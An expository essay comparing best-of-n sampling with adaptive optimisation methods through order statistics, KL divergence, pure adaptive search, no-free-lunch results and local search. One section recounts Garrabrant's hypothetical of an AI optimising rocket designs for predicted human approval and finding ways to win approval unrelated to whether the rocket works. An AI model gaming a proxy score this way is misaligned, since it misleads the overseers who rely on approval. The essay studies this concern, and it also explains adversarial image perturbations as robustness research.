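# Is real optimisation like picking the best of many independent samples?

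## The best-of-n model and what it assumes

Optimisation is the search, among many possible candidates, for one with a high score. The candidates may be rocket designs, answers to a question or settings of a neural network, and the score may be a measurement, a test result or a person's rating. People who reason about optimisation in general often model it as drawing n candidates at random, scoring them all and keeping the best. In this model, optimising harder means raising n. The model is easy to calculate with, and several arguments about the safety of powerful AI systems rely on it. Most real optimisers, however, appear to start somewhere, look at how well they are doing and adjust. How much of what holds for the model also holds for them is an open question, and the answer may differ from one process to the next.

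Picking the best of many independent samples is called best-of-n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) defines it in three steps: draw n candidates independently from one distribution, called the base distribution, score each candidate, and return the one with the highest score. When the candidates are a language model's answers to a prompt, the base distribution is the model itself, treated as a distribution over everything it might write, and researchers call it a policy. Best-of-n is also used in practice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, list uses that range from improving a model's answers to breaking its safeguards.

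### How far the best of n gets

If ties never occur, the best of n independent samples sits, on average, at the edge of the top 1/(n+1) of the base distribution, whatever the distribution of scores. That is the top 9% for ten samples and the top 0.1% for a thousand. This follows from looking at each sample's rank in the base distribution, a number between 0 and 1, where 0.9 means better than 90% of what the base distribution produces. A random sample's rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n samples has a rank below t only if all n samples do, which has probability tⁿ, so its average rank is n/(n+1).

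The fraction n/(n+1) is also the chance that the winner beats one fresh draw, since each of n+1 independent draws is equally likely to be the best. For language models, which can produce the same output twice, Beirami and colleagues prove that the fraction is an upper limit on this chance. Mroueh's *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that best-of-n does at least as well as the base distribution at every quantile, not just on average, so an unlucky run of best-of-n scores at least as high as an equally unlucky single draw.

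The expected score at a given rank depends on the shape of the distribution. The usual example is the normal, or bell-shaped, distribution, because a sum of many small independent contributions is roughly normal. The expected maximum of n standard normal draws is the integral of n·x·Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹·φ(x) over all x, where φ is the normal density and Φ is the chance of a draw below x. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the formula for any rank. The integral has no closed form, so people evaluate it numerically. For ten draws, the expected maximum is 1.53875 standard deviations above the mean, according to a table from the University of Washington. Chen and Tyler (1999), in *Accurate Approximation to the Extreme Order Statistics of Gaussian Samples*, found that the standard normal quantile at 0.5264^(1/n) is a quick and close approximation.

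The table below compares the normal case with its usual rule of thumb, √(2 ln n), and with an exponential distribution, which has a heavier upper tail (very high values are more likely). All values are in standard deviations above the mean.

| Draws (n) | Normal, expected maximum | √(2 ln n) | Exponential, expected maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 1.93 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 4.19 |
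| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 6.49 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 13.39 |

The rule of thumb has a short derivation. The blogger tsvibt explains in *The power of selection* (2022) that the best of n draws is about as extreme as a value that occurs on average once in n draws; the chance of getting at least one draw that extreme is about 63%. The chance that a normal draw exceeds c standard deviations falls off roughly as e^(−c²/2). Setting this equal to 1/n and solving for c gives √(2 ln n). Gwern notes in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* that this is an upper bound, and a very poor estimate when n is small.

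Best-of-n needs many draws to make progress because no draw builds on an earlier one. Halving the top share in which the winner lands requires twice as many draws, and on a normal distribution each further standard deviation shrinks that share by a larger factor than the last. About one draw in 44 exceeds two standard deviations, one in 741 exceeds three, one in 32,000 exceeds four and one in 3.5 million exceeds five. Going from two to three therefore takes 17 times as many draws, from three to four 43 times as many, and from four to five 110 times as many. According to calculations that Gwern reports, the best of ten billion draws reaches 6.45 standard deviations. The result also depends on luck. Grossmann computed that the best of 1,000 normal draws falls between 2.68 and 4.05 standard deviations in 95% of cases, a range wider than the average gain from using 1,000 draws instead of 100.

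The tail of the score distribution affects how far the best of n samples lies above the mean, but not its average percentile rank. For an exponential distribution, each further standard deviation requires about 2.7 times as many draws, so the best of a million lies nearly three times as many standard deviations above the mean as it would for a normal distribution. If the chance of exceeding x falls off as 1/x³, a thousand times as many draws give a best score ten times as high. If scores are spread evenly between two limits, the best can never be more than 1.73 standard deviations above the mean, however large n is. In all these cases, the best of a thousand draws is on average at the top 0.1%. The claim that a million samples give "about five standard deviations" of quality therefore assumes a normal tail, and nobody has observed the tail that far out for essays or rocket designs.

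### Bits of selection and KL divergence

Since the rank does not depend on the shape of the distribution, it is a natural basis for a unit of optimisation. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed taking the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, then calculating the base-2 logarithm of its inverse. An outcome that only one random draw in 1,024 would match thus represents 10 bits of selection. Best-of-n supplies about log₂(n) bits, so each additional bit requires twice as many draws. A thousand draws supply about 10 bits, and a million supply about 20.

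John Wentworth applied the same arithmetic to hiring in *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* (2021). Finding a person who passes k independent tests, each of which half the population fails, takes about 2ᵏ candidates, so testing everyone on Earth yields at most about 34 bits of selection. Training someone in k skills may produce an equally rare person, but it takes roughly the work of k courses, which grows in proportion to the number of skills rather than exponentially.

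Bits measure how rare an outcome is, which can differ from how much effort it took to reach. Readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that his number doesn't account for how many trials the search took. One of them compared an optimiser that climbs a single hill with another that finds the highest peak among many hills. If the two end points are equally rare, both optimisers get the same number of bits, though the second task looks much harder. Yudkowsky answered that he meant to measure only the result, and that a space that is hard for one kind of search may be easy for another. His answer is right, but it means that bits measure the effort of reaching an outcome only when the search works by independent sampling.

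The other common measure compares whole distributions. KL divergence is the average, over candidates from the optimised distribution, of the logarithm of how much more probable each has become than it was under the base distribution. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. For best-of-n the calculation takes two lines. If scores are continuous, selection multiplies the density of a candidate of rank F by nFⁿ⁻¹, as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) states. The logarithm of that factor is ln n + (n−1) ln F, and the average of ln F over winners is −1/n, which leaves

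KL = ln n − (n−1)/n.

For n = 60,000 the formula gives a KL divergence of 11.0 − 1.0 = 10.0 nats. OpenAI uses this example in a post on the risks of optimising a proxy score, which is easier to measure than the true value people care about. OpenAI treats KL divergence as the amount of optimisation applied and concludes that best-of-n suits small amounts, because its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n.

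The formula is exact when no two draws can tie. Many papers applied it to language models without that condition, but Beirami and colleagues showed that in general it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the good one with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so its KL divergence from the original model never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly correct when n² times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1, so that few outputs are drawn more than once. Yes-or-no answers never meet that condition, but long free-form answers probably do at moderate n.

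### The assumptions

All of this arithmetic assumes that the base distribution stays fixed, so the last draw comes from the same distribution as the first, whatever the earlier draws produced. No feasible number of draws is likely to produce an outcome with a probability of one in 2³⁰⁰ under the base distribution. If a search can shift the distribution it draws from, the same outcome may become common after enough shifts.

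The best-of-n model also assumes that the draws are independent. Ten copies of one candidate are no better than one draw, and partial correlation reduces the benefit gradually. If every pair of normal draws has correlation ρ, the expected maximum's distance above the mean is multiplied by √(1−ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

Best-of-n uses scores only once, at the end, to rank the candidates, so the tenth score has no effect on the eleventh candidate. An adaptive search uses earlier scores to determine which candidates come next, so its performance depends on the landscape, which is the score of every possible candidate together with which candidates are neighbours. Shuffling all the scores at random among equally likely candidates would not change how well best-of-n performs, because it makes no use of neighbours, but a search that climbs from neighbour to neighbour would lose the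 slopes it depends on. A climbing search can also get permanently stuck at a local optimum, a candidate better than all its neighbours but not necessarily the best overall, while best-of-n cannot, because it ignores neighbours.

Finally, best-of-n keeps or discards each candidate whole, so a good opening in a bad essay is lost with the rest. tsvibt calculates how much this matters when a score is the sum of k equal, independent normal parts. Choosing the best of n versions of each part separately gives √k times the gain of choosing the best of n wholes. With 100 parts and ten versions of each, that is 15.4 standard deviations instead of 1.54, from the same material. Matching it with whole candidates would take around 10⁵³ of them. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves a related result for sequences of symbols with an additive score. The number of whole sequences needed for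 a fixed gain in the average score per symbol grows exponentially with their length, while selecting symbol by symbol avoids this exponential growth. The paper acknowledges that real language has neither independent symbols nor additive scores, and that scoring every symbol can take a lot of computation. tsvibt's calculation shows how large the gain is when parts can be judged separately, but not how often they can be.

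Four processes may break these assumptions. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, computes which small change to the current candidate would improve its score fastest, and makes that change. Evolutionary search produces altered copies of the best candidates so far. In iterative refinement, a person or a model revises a draft to fix its faults, which is a form of reuse because each new attempt starts from an earlier good result instead of from scratch. Planning builds a course of action in pieces and uses predictions of the consequences to drop bad beginnings early. All four use information about quality to guide the search before it ends. They may still end up with results similar to those of best-of-n, because similar candidates may have such different scores that this information is useless.

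### Garrabrant's question

Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, raised this problem in 2019. He wrote that when he thought about optimising for some quantity, he often pictured sampling points and taking the highest, and that he used "n bits of optimisation" to mean taking the best of 2ⁿ samples. He suspected that this was a poor model of most forms of optimisation, but allowed that it might be a good model of many. In that case, any optimiser's work could be converted into bits and compared with any other's.

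Garrabrant's motive was practical. Suppose an AI system designs a rocket to written specifications, and a person looks at the designs one by one until one wins approval. Human approval is then an independent test. In a second procedure, the system also has an accurate model of the human and optimises its designs for predicted approval before the person sees any. Garrabrant worried more about the second procedure. Approval might track real value well among sampled designs, even a large number of them, but badly among designs that a local search had pushed towards approval, because the search could find ways to win approval that have little to do with whether the rocket flies. He said that this was an intuition, and that he might be underestimating how many designs the first procedure would have to go through.

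He proposed testing it with an experiment that defines a true value and a proxy score. Some candidates would come from random sampling, and others from sampling followed by local search on the proxy. The experiment would then compare the true value of candidates from the two groups *with the same proxy score*. Others soon ran a small version with neural networks, and its results belong with the evidence on learned reward models.

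Holding the score equal separates his worry from two other questions that are easily confused with it. The first is how far a process gets for the same effort, and the answer can depend on whether effort means candidates scored or computation spent. The second is whether the process gets stuck. Best-of-n keeps improving, though more and more slowly, as long as the base distribution contains better candidates, whereas an adaptive search may climb quickly and then stop at a local optimum. How far a process gets compared with best-of-n doesn't determine whether it produces the same kind of outcome.

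Among candidates with the same score, best-of-n picks each with probability proportional to how common it is in the base distribution. Its winner is therefore a typical member of that distribution at that score. Safety proposals such as quantilizers, which pick at random from the top share of a base distribution, depend on this typicality. Adaptive search need not preserve it. A local search reaches the same score through a series of steps, and the candidates that are easiest to reach this way may be ones that random sampling would almost never produce.

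## A smooth slope in many dimensions: where feedback wins exponentially

The difference between best-of-n and adaptive search is easiest to calculate on a landscape with one even slope. Let each candidate be a unit vector in d dimensions (an arrow of length 1 described by d numbers), and let its score be its component along one hidden direction. A candidate pointing along the hidden direction scores 1, one pointing the opposite way scores −1, and one at right angles to it scores 0. In a design problem, d would be the number of adjustable settings, and the hidden direction would be the best combination of changes to them.

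### What random draws reach

If the base distribution is uniform over all directions, the average score is 0. The squares of a unit vector's d components add to 1, and no direction is special, so the squared score averages 1/d and the standard deviation of the score is 1/√d. For large d the scores are close to normally distributed, and the best of n draws reaches about √(2 ln n / d). In 1,000 dimensions one standard deviation is 0.032, so the best of a thousand draws scores about 0.10 and the best of a million about 0.15.

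A score of 0.5 in 1,000 dimensions lies 15.8 standard deviations above the mean. The rule of thumb implies that reaching it takes about 10⁵⁴ draws, and the tail of the normal distribution gives 10⁵⁶. Both figures are far too low, because the score can never exceed 1 and its distribution thins out faster than a normal one. The exact calculation uses the area of a spherical cap, the part of the sphere where the score exceeds some value t. Candidates with score s form a smaller sphere of radius √(1−s²), which makes the density of scores proportional to (1−s²)^((d−3)/2). Integrating from t to 1 gives, to a close approximation,

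P(score > t) ≈ (1−t²)^((d−1)/2) / (t·√(2πd)).

With d = 1,000 and t = 0.5, the numerator is 0.75^499.5, or 10^−62.4, and the denominator is about 40. The chance per draw is about 10⁻⁶⁴, so best-of-n needs about 10⁶⁴ draws on average, or 213 bits of selection. This is consistent with a general inequality used in *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016), which gives an upper bound of about 10⁻⁶¹ on the chance per draw. To be 99% sure of success, a searcher needs 4.6 times the average number of draws, by a formula in *Improving exploration strategies in large dimensions and rate of convergence* (Noonan and Zhigljavsky, 2022) that applies to any target a single draw rarely hits.

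The dimension appears in the exponent, so doubling it roughly squares the number of draws.

### Using the scores

Best-of-n uses its scores only to pick a winner, but on this landscape they contain much more information. The n random vectors span n of the d dimensions, and their scores determine exactly the part of the hidden direction that lies within that span. That part has an average squared length of n/d, so a candidate pointing along it scores about √(n/d), while the best single draw scores about √(2 ln n / d). In 1,000 dimensions, a searcher can therefore reach a score of 0.5 with 250 random draws and some linear algebra, and can determine the hidden direction completely with 1,000 draws.

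The algebra is trivial if the searcher tests the d axis directions, which are also candidates. Each one's score is one component of the hidden direction, so d evaluations reveal the direction and one more confirms a score of 1. On a slope whose starting height is unknown, the searcher scores the starting point and then nudges each of the d coordinates in turn, which also takes d+1 evaluations. Optimisation researchers call this numerical differentiation, and Larson, Menickelly and Wild (2019), in *Derivative-Free Optimization Methods*, warn that the accuracy of the estimates can limit the search.

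If computer code calculates the score, even the d+1 evaluations are often unnecessary. Algorithmic differentiation applies the chain rule to each operation in the code and produces the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. According to Larson and colleagues, the resulting program takes about as much computation as the original. One gradient then points to the best candidate, and in any dimension, finding it takes roughly as much computation as scoring a few random draws.

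One gradient is enough here because the slope is the same everywhere. On a curved landscape, a gradient is accurate only near the point where it was measured, so the searcher has to take many steps and measure again after each one. A gradient doesn't help on a landscape without a usable slope.

### Blind hill climbing

Blind hill climbing makes much weaker use of feedback. The climber takes a step in a random direction and keeps the new point only if it scores higher. The step's component along the hidden direction has a standard deviation of 1/√d of the step's length. Half of all steps go downhill, and the climber discards them, so they gain nothing. A standard normal variable with its negative half set to zero averages 1/√(2π), or 0.40, so the average gain per try is about 0.4/√d of a step length. In 1,000 dimensions that is 1.3% of a step, so it takes about 79 tries to gain as much as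 one gradient step of the same length.

This comparison counts tries and keeps step length equal, but it lets the climber travel further in total. To rise by one unit in 1,000 dimensions, a climber taking small steps follows a path about 40 units long, most of it sideways, while a searcher that follows the gradient moves one unit. The extra distance is harmless if only the number of evaluations matters, but it is a serious handicap if the result has to stay close to where it started.

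The climber's average gain per try also depends on how it chooses its steps. If it changes one coordinate at a time and only one of the d coordinates affects the score, the average gain is only 1/(2d) of a step length, because nearly every try changes a coordinate that doesn't matter. A step in a fully random direction changes every coordinate a little and gains 0.4/√d of a step length on average, wherever the hidden direction lies.

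For a fair comparison with best-of-n, the climber should also stay on the unit sphere. A step of length ε from a point with score s then loses about sε²/2, because the sphere curves away from the slope. With the best choice of ε, the average gain per try is about 0.2(1−s²)/(s·d). Climbing from 0 to 0.5 therefore takes about 0.7d tries, or some 700 in 1,000 dimensions. Best-of-n needs about 10⁶⁴ draws to reach the same score, even though this crude method uses only whether each try raised the score.

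But the climber must shorten its steps as it rises. If it keeps taking steps of length 0.5 along the sphere, at a score of 0.9 a step raises the score only when its uphill component is at least about 17 standard deviations above average. Glasmachers, who analyses such hill climbers, notes that without an adjustable step size they can be as slow as pure random search. The traditional remedy is to adjust the step length so that about one step in five raises the score.

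At equal scores, the candidates these searches produce are indistinguishable from those produced by best-of-n. Every candidate that scores 0.5 has the same component along the hidden direction, and candidates differ only in their sideways part. A random draw has no preferred sideways direction, and neither does a climber that starts at a random point and takes random steps. A searcher that starts at a random point and follows the gradient until it scores 0.5 keeps its initial, random sideways direction. So although adaptive search is exponentially faster on this landscape, it still finds typical candidates, because the landscape's symmetry makes every sideways direction equivalent.

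### Pure adaptive search

An idealised procedure called pure adaptive search gives a general answer to how much adaptivity could gain on landscapes less simple than a single slope. Patel, Smith and Zabinsky analysed it in *Pure adaptive search in Monte Carlo optimization* (1989). It draws the first candidate uniformly from all candidates, and each later one uniformly from those that score better than the previous draw.

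We can compare pure adaptive search with best-of-n by counting how often independent draws set a new record. Each of the first i draws is equally likely to be the best so far, so draw i sets a record with probability 1/i. The expected number of records in n draws is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about ln n + 0.58. A thousand draws contain about 7.5 records on average, and a million contain about 14.4. A draw that sets a record is equally likely to be any candidate better than the previous record, and pure adaptive search draws its next candidate in the same way. It therefore produces the records of a random search without the failed draws between them, so k of its steps match about eᵏ independent draws.

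The same result follows from tracking the share of candidates better than the current one. Each step multiplies this share by a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The natural logarithm of such a number averages −1, so after k steps the share is typically around e⁻ᵏ, and each step adds about 1.44 bits of selection.

Zabinsky and Smith made the argument precise in 1992. Yee (2003), in *Pure Adaptive Search in Global Optimization*, sets out their proof that the number of random draws needed for k records is e^(k+o(k)) with probability 1, where o(k) becomes negligible compared with k as k grows. Reaching the top fraction p of candidates takes 1 + ln(1/p) steps on average, with a variance of ln(1/p). Zabinsky et al. (1995) proved that the link with record values also holds for finite sets of candidates.

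The table applies these formulas to the single slope and gives the approximate number of evaluations needed to reach a score of 0.5.

| Method | d = 100 | d = 1,000 | d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 20 million | 10⁶⁴ | 10⁶²⁷ |
| Blind hill climbing on the sphere, best step length | 70 | 700 | 7,000 |
| Random draws, all scores combined | 25 | 250 | 2,500 |
| Pure adaptive search | 18 | 148 | 1,444 |

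Zabinsky and Smith also proved a theorem about a wide class of landscapes. It requires the candidates to form a closed, bounded and convex region of d-dimensional space, meaning that the straight line between any two candidates stays inside the region. The unit vectors of the single slope don't meet this condition, because they form only the surface of a sphere, but the step counts in the table don't depend on it. The theorem also requires a limit on how steep the landscape can be: over any distance, the score changes by at most κ times that distance. This is called a Lipschitz condition. If Δ is the greatest distance between two candidates, pure adaptive search comes within ε of the best possible score after an average of at most

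1 + d·ln(κΔ/ε)

steps. To see why, shrink the whole region towards the best candidate by the factor ε/(κΔ). Because the region is convex, the shrunken copy lies inside it. Every point of the copy is within ε/κ of the best candidate, so its score is within ε of the best. The copy fills a share (ε/(κΔ))ᵈ of the region, and the logarithm in the formula for the number of steps turns this power of d into a multiple of d.

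The number of steps therefore grows at most linearly with the dimension if κΔ/ε stays fixed, while the number of independent draws may grow exponentially. If ε is 1% of κΔ, pure adaptive search needs at most 47 steps on average in 10 dimensions and 93 in 20. Pure random search may need as many as 10²⁰ draws in 10 dimensions and 10⁴⁰ in 20. In a cube with sides of fixed length, Δ grows as √d, so the bound on the number of steps rises slightly faster than linearly.

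The theorem's conditions allow a landscape to have thousands of local optima. Pure adaptive search still cannot get stuck at any of them, because it samples from everything better than its current point, including points on distant, higher peaks. Its candidates are the record-breaking samples of a random search, so at any given score they are as typical of the base distribution as best-of-n's winners. A search can therefore be exponentially faster than best-of-n without favouring unusual candidates.

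### The cost of drawing only improvements

Yee ends by asking whether linear growth is too good to be true. The hard part is drawing from the improving region. The obvious method, drawing from the whole region and discarding everything that isn't an improvement, is pure random search again, so k steps take about eᵏ draws.

The single slope shows how much information pure adaptive search assumes. After k evaluations, a searcher who sees only scores knows the hidden direction's components in at most k dimensions. Its next candidate cannot score more than √(k/d) on average, however it chose the earlier ones. In 1,000 dimensions, this searcher therefore needs about 250 evaluations to average a score of 0.5, while pure adaptive search reaches 0.5 in 148 steps. Pure adaptive search is faster because drawing uniformly from the candidates that score above, say, 0.3 already requires knowing which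 way the hidden direction points.

Yee gives a more extreme example, where the goal is to find the lowest value. The landscape is flat except for a tiny dip of radius ε inside a sphere of radius 1. A random point falls into the dip with probability εᵈ. Pure adaptive search would land in it by its second draw, because the dip is the only improvement. If the procedure could also accept points with the same value as the current one, it would wander over the flat part for an exponentially long time. The 1989 version did accept such points, but it dealt only with convex problems, where the only flat part is at the optimum.

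On convex problems, pure adaptive search can be approximated with a reasonable amount of computation. Reaume, Romeijn and Smith (1999), in *Implementing pure adaptive search for global optimization using Markov chain sampling*, replaced the uniform draw with a random walk inside the improving region, long enough that its end point is almost uniformly distributed. The total computation is roughly the number of pure adaptive steps multiplied by the computation per walk. For convex problems both grow only polynomially with the dimension, so the total does too. This works because the improving region of a convex problem is one connected piece, with no narrow bottleneck between large parts of it to slow the walk. When the region is split into scattered pieces, a walk that starts in one may never reach the others.

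A variant called hesitant adaptive search covers the cases between the ideal and blind sampling. *Hesitant Adaptive Search with Estimation and Quantile Adaptive Search for Global Optimization* (Linz and Zabinsky, 2022) describes it as a framework for analysis that isn't meant to be run directly. At each step it draws from the improving region with probability b and otherwise stays put. If b is constant, the expected number of steps is at most 1 + (1/b)·ln(1/p), so a search that improves on one try in a hundred takes about a hundred times as many steps as the ideal, and that number still grows linearly with the dimension. If b equals the share of all candidates that are better than the current one, the paper's formula gives 1/p, the same as pure random search. Whether growth is linear or exponential therefore depends on how quickly the chance of improvement falls as the search gets better.

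Noisy scores increase the number of evaluations needed, because a better score no longer guarantees a better candidate. Linz and Zabinsky analyse a search that scores each candidate repeatedly and averages the results, assuming normally distributed noise of known size. Under certain further conditions, the number of evaluations grows at most as the cube of the dimension, which is much faster than linear growth but far slower than exponential. Their analysis also suggests that it is better to use evaluations to try new candidates than to measure old ones more accurately.

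### Random and chosen changes to an image

Image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures, are a real example of a nearly even slope in many dimensions. A picture made of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and boundaries separate points with different labels. If a picture is at distance r from the nearest boundary, a change of length r in exactly the right direction is enough to alter its label. A random change of the same length moves the picture only about r/√d towards the boundary, so it would have to be about √d times as long to alter the label.

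Alhussein Fawzi and two co-authors had studied this gap for simple classifiers in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015). A year later, Fawzi and colleagues proved that the factor √d also holds for classifiers with curved boundaries, as long as the curvature is small enough. They also covered the range between random and chosen changes. The shortest change that works within m randomly chosen dimensions is √(d/m) times as long as the shortest possible. This restates the earlier formula for combining scores, because knowing the slope in m random dimensions gives √(m/d) of the full effect. When m is 1% of d, a change ten times as long as the shortest one is enough, and it might still be invisible on a large picture.

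They tested the formula on four neural networks that were standard at the time, using 1,000 random pictures for each. For values of m from 1% of d up to d, the measured lengths averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction, though individual results varied widely when m was small. In one example, an imperceptible, deliberately chosen change made a network label a picture of a cauliflower "artichoke". Random noise had to be about 400 times as strong to have the same effect, and it was plainly visible. They also added a combination of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" to a picture, too faintly to see, and the network labelled the result "pineapple".

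Best-of-n would do badly at this task. If √d is 400 and the noise is ten times as long as the shortest effective change, a random pattern crosses a flat boundary about once in 10³⁵⁰ draws. The winning picture would still look like a cauliflower with faint noise on it, much like the picture made with the gradient. Drawing whole photographs at random and keeping the one with the highest artichoke score would probably find an artichoke. The base distribution determines which outcomes are typical, so it has to be specified when comparing sampling with a gradient.

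The factor √d doesn't explain why boundaries lie so close to ordinary pictures. Some later theory attributes this to high-dimensional geometry. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that even a small set of misclassified points can lie close to a large share of all points when the data are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. Real pictures probably aren't spread out like that. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) points out that if each class of picture occupies a small region, the assumptions behind these results fail and theory alone cannot settle whether such errors are inevitable. Robust classifiers may then exist if the regions are also far enough apart, but *From Approximation to Emergence* describes learning problems where a robust classifier exists and a broad class of algorithms cannot find it efficiently.

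## Landscapes where feedback is useless or misleading

The best-of-n model is exactly right when each candidate's score is an independent random draw, fixed before the search begins but unknown to the searcher. On this landscape, unlike on the slope, a score contains no information about where higher scores are. Bernard Derrida introduced it as a simplified picture of disordered magnets, and physicists call it the random energy model.

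Each candidate's score on this landscape is an independent draw from the same distribution, so earlier scores don't help a search predict the score of an untried candidate. This is true whatever rule the search uses to pick its next candidate, even if the rule depends on every score so far. The scores of k different candidates therefore have the same joint distribution as k independent draws, and the best of them has the same distribution as the best of k independent draws. Hill climbing, evolution and best-of-n all do equally well, as long as none of them re-evaluates a candidate.

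If every string of 1,000 bits has an independent standard normal score, the highest of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ scores lies about 37 standard deviations above the mean. The best of a million different strings averages 4.86 standard deviations above it, whatever method chooses them. A string is a local optimum if it scores higher than all 1,000 strings that differ from it in one bit, so about one string in 1,001 is a local optimum. A hill climber soon gets stuck at one, and its position there does not indicate where the better strings are.

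### The no-free-lunch theorem

A theorem in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) extends this result to an average over all landscapes. It assumes a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores, and gives equal weight to every possible assignment of scores to candidates. On average over these landscapes, any two algorithms that never revisit a candidate have the same chance of producing any given sequence of scores. An algorithm that always moves downhill therefore finds high scores as often, on average, as one that always moves uphill.

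The theorem follows from the argument about the random energy model, because choosing uniformly among all assignments is the same as drawing each candidate's score independently and uniformly. Wolpert and Macready note that the result also holds for non-uniform distributions if the draws are independent, and for the average over all ways of shuffling a fixed list of scores.

If an algorithm beats random search on some landscapes, it must lose to random search on others. Wolpert and Macready conclude that an algorithm's success on a few test problems is weak evidence of how it will do on different ones. They add that a problem's structure helps only if the searcher knows what it is and chooses an algorithm that fits it.

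The theorem allows hill climbing to beat guessing on real problems, because real problems are not a uniform sample of all landscapes. There are 2^1,048,576 landscapes that mark each 20-bit string as a pass or a fail, but fewer than 2^1,000,000 computer programs are shorter than a million bits, so such programs can produce fewer than one in 2^48,576 of these landscapes. Nearly all the landscapes that the theorem averages over are random tables with no short description. The performance of a rocket, by contrast, follows from a few physical laws. Wolpert and Macready say that no class of problems met in practice is uniform in this way.

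But a short description doesn't guarantee a useful slope. A cryptographic hash function is a short program designed so that changing one bit of the input changes the output unpredictably, so anyone looking for an input with a particular hash is in practice limited to best-of-n. Parity functions also have very short descriptions, and they can defeat the training of neural networks.

The theorem also counts distinct evaluations and ignores computing time, and it excludes methods such as branch and bound, which examine partial solutions to rule out whole groups of candidates. One algorithm may have the same average as another but beat it by a wide margin on a few landscapes and lose narrowly on many. Someone who cares mostly about avoiding large failures would have good reason to prefer the first.

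### A trap for hill climbers

Adaptive search can do worse than independent sampling when feedback leads it away from the best solution. Suppose a string of 20 bits scores its number of ones, except that the string of all zeros scores 21. A hill climber starts at a random string, flips one random bit at a time and keeps each change that raises the score. It reaches the string of all ones, which scores 20, after about 58 tries on average. Every one-bit change from there lowers the score to 19, so the climber never leaves.

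Random sampling finds the string of all zeros with probability 1/2²⁰ per draw, so it needs 1,048,576 draws on average. The climber finds it only if it starts there, or starts at one of the 20 strings with a single 1 and happens to flip that bit first. The total probability is 2/2²⁰, or 1 in 524,288, and running the climber longer after it fails doesn't help.

Whether the climber has done badly depends on how much the string of all zeros is worth. That string scores 21, so the climber falls only one point short. For the same effort, the best of 58 random strings scores about 15, five points less than the climber. If the string of all zeros scored 1,000 instead, the climber would behave in almost the same way but miss nearly all the available value.

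Pure adaptive search would find the string of all zeros in 8.5 steps on average, according to a formula that Zabinsky and colleagues prove for finite sets. This speed depends on the assumption that the search has a way to draw from the better candidates.

Local search may also lose because of a poor starting point. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Neighbourhood Search and Local Descent* (2024) finds that blind search is likely to beat local search when the starting point is poor and neighbouring candidates differ little in score. On the 20-bit landscape, a climber that starts with two ones gains at most one point per try, while a single random draw scores 10 on average.

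### Restarts are best-of-n over local optima

A common remedy for getting stuck is to restart from another point. If each climb starts at an independent random point, the local optima reached are also independent samples, so keeping the best result of n climbs is again best-of-n. The same rank arithmetic applies, but the base distribution is now over local optima, and each optimum's probability is the chance that a random start leads to it.

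How useful this is depends on the new base distribution. In the trap, about one climb in 524,288 ends at the best string, all zeros, and each climb takes about 58 evaluations. A climber with restarts therefore needs some 30 million evaluations to find that string, about 29 times as many as plain random sampling.

On most practical problems, local optima are much better than random candidates, so restarting a local search beats plain sampling. But Lourenço, Martin and Stützle explain in *Iterated Local Search* that restarts lose their value as problems grow. On large typical problems, the average local optimum is worse than the best solution by a fixed percentage, while the spread around that average, also as a percentage of the best solution's value, shrinks towards zero. One plausible reason is that a large solution has many nearly independent parts, so better-than-average results in some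 offset worse-than-average results in others. The relative spread would then fall as one over the square root of the size, and restarts on a problem 100 times as large would bring a tenth of the percentage gain. Much better solutions exist, but they are so far out in the tail of the distribution that independent climbs almost never end at them.

Iterated local search makes a moderate random change to the current local optimum instead of restarting from a random point. It then climbs again and, in the simplest version, keeps the result only if it is better. Lourenço and colleagues compared this method with random restarts on the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour of a set of cities. Each method had 120 seconds on the same kind of computer. With 783 cities, tours were on average 2.46% longer than the shortest possible using restarts and 0.12% longer using iterated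 search. With 5,915 cities, the figures were 6.90% and 0.66%. On a 100-city problem, both methods found the shortest tour every time.

Part of this advantage is speed, because a climb from a slightly altered good tour is short. In the same 120 seconds on the 783-city problem, iterated search completed 21,937 climbs and restarts completed 1,340. Extra speed alone would help little, since taking 16 times as many independent draws from a normal distribution raises the expected best by only about 0.7 standard deviations. Another version of iterated search moved to each new local optimum whether or not it was better, and its tours were 1.37% too long. Most of the remaining improvement, from 1.37% to 0.12%, therefore came from using the scores to decide which tour to alter next.

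Feedback between runs can mislead too. On a problem of assigning 30 facilities to locations, Lourenço and colleagues ran an iterated search that made small changes and never accepted a worse solution. Its average score was 2.51, against 0.77 for random restarts (lower is better), because it kept returning to the same local optimum. When they let the search accept worse solutions, or start afresh after a long run without improvement, the score fell to 0.0 with the same small changes.

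### Correlation without feedback

Positive correlation by itself lowers the expected value of the best draw, so the resemblance among adaptive search's candidates does not explain its success. For equally correlated normal draws with the same mean and variance, a correlation of ρ multiplies the expected gap between the best draw and the mean by √(1−ρ). Slepian's inequality covers unequal correlations. If two sets of jointly normal variables have the same means and variances, and every pair in the first set is at least as correlated as the matching pair in the second, the first set's expected maximum is no higher than the second's.

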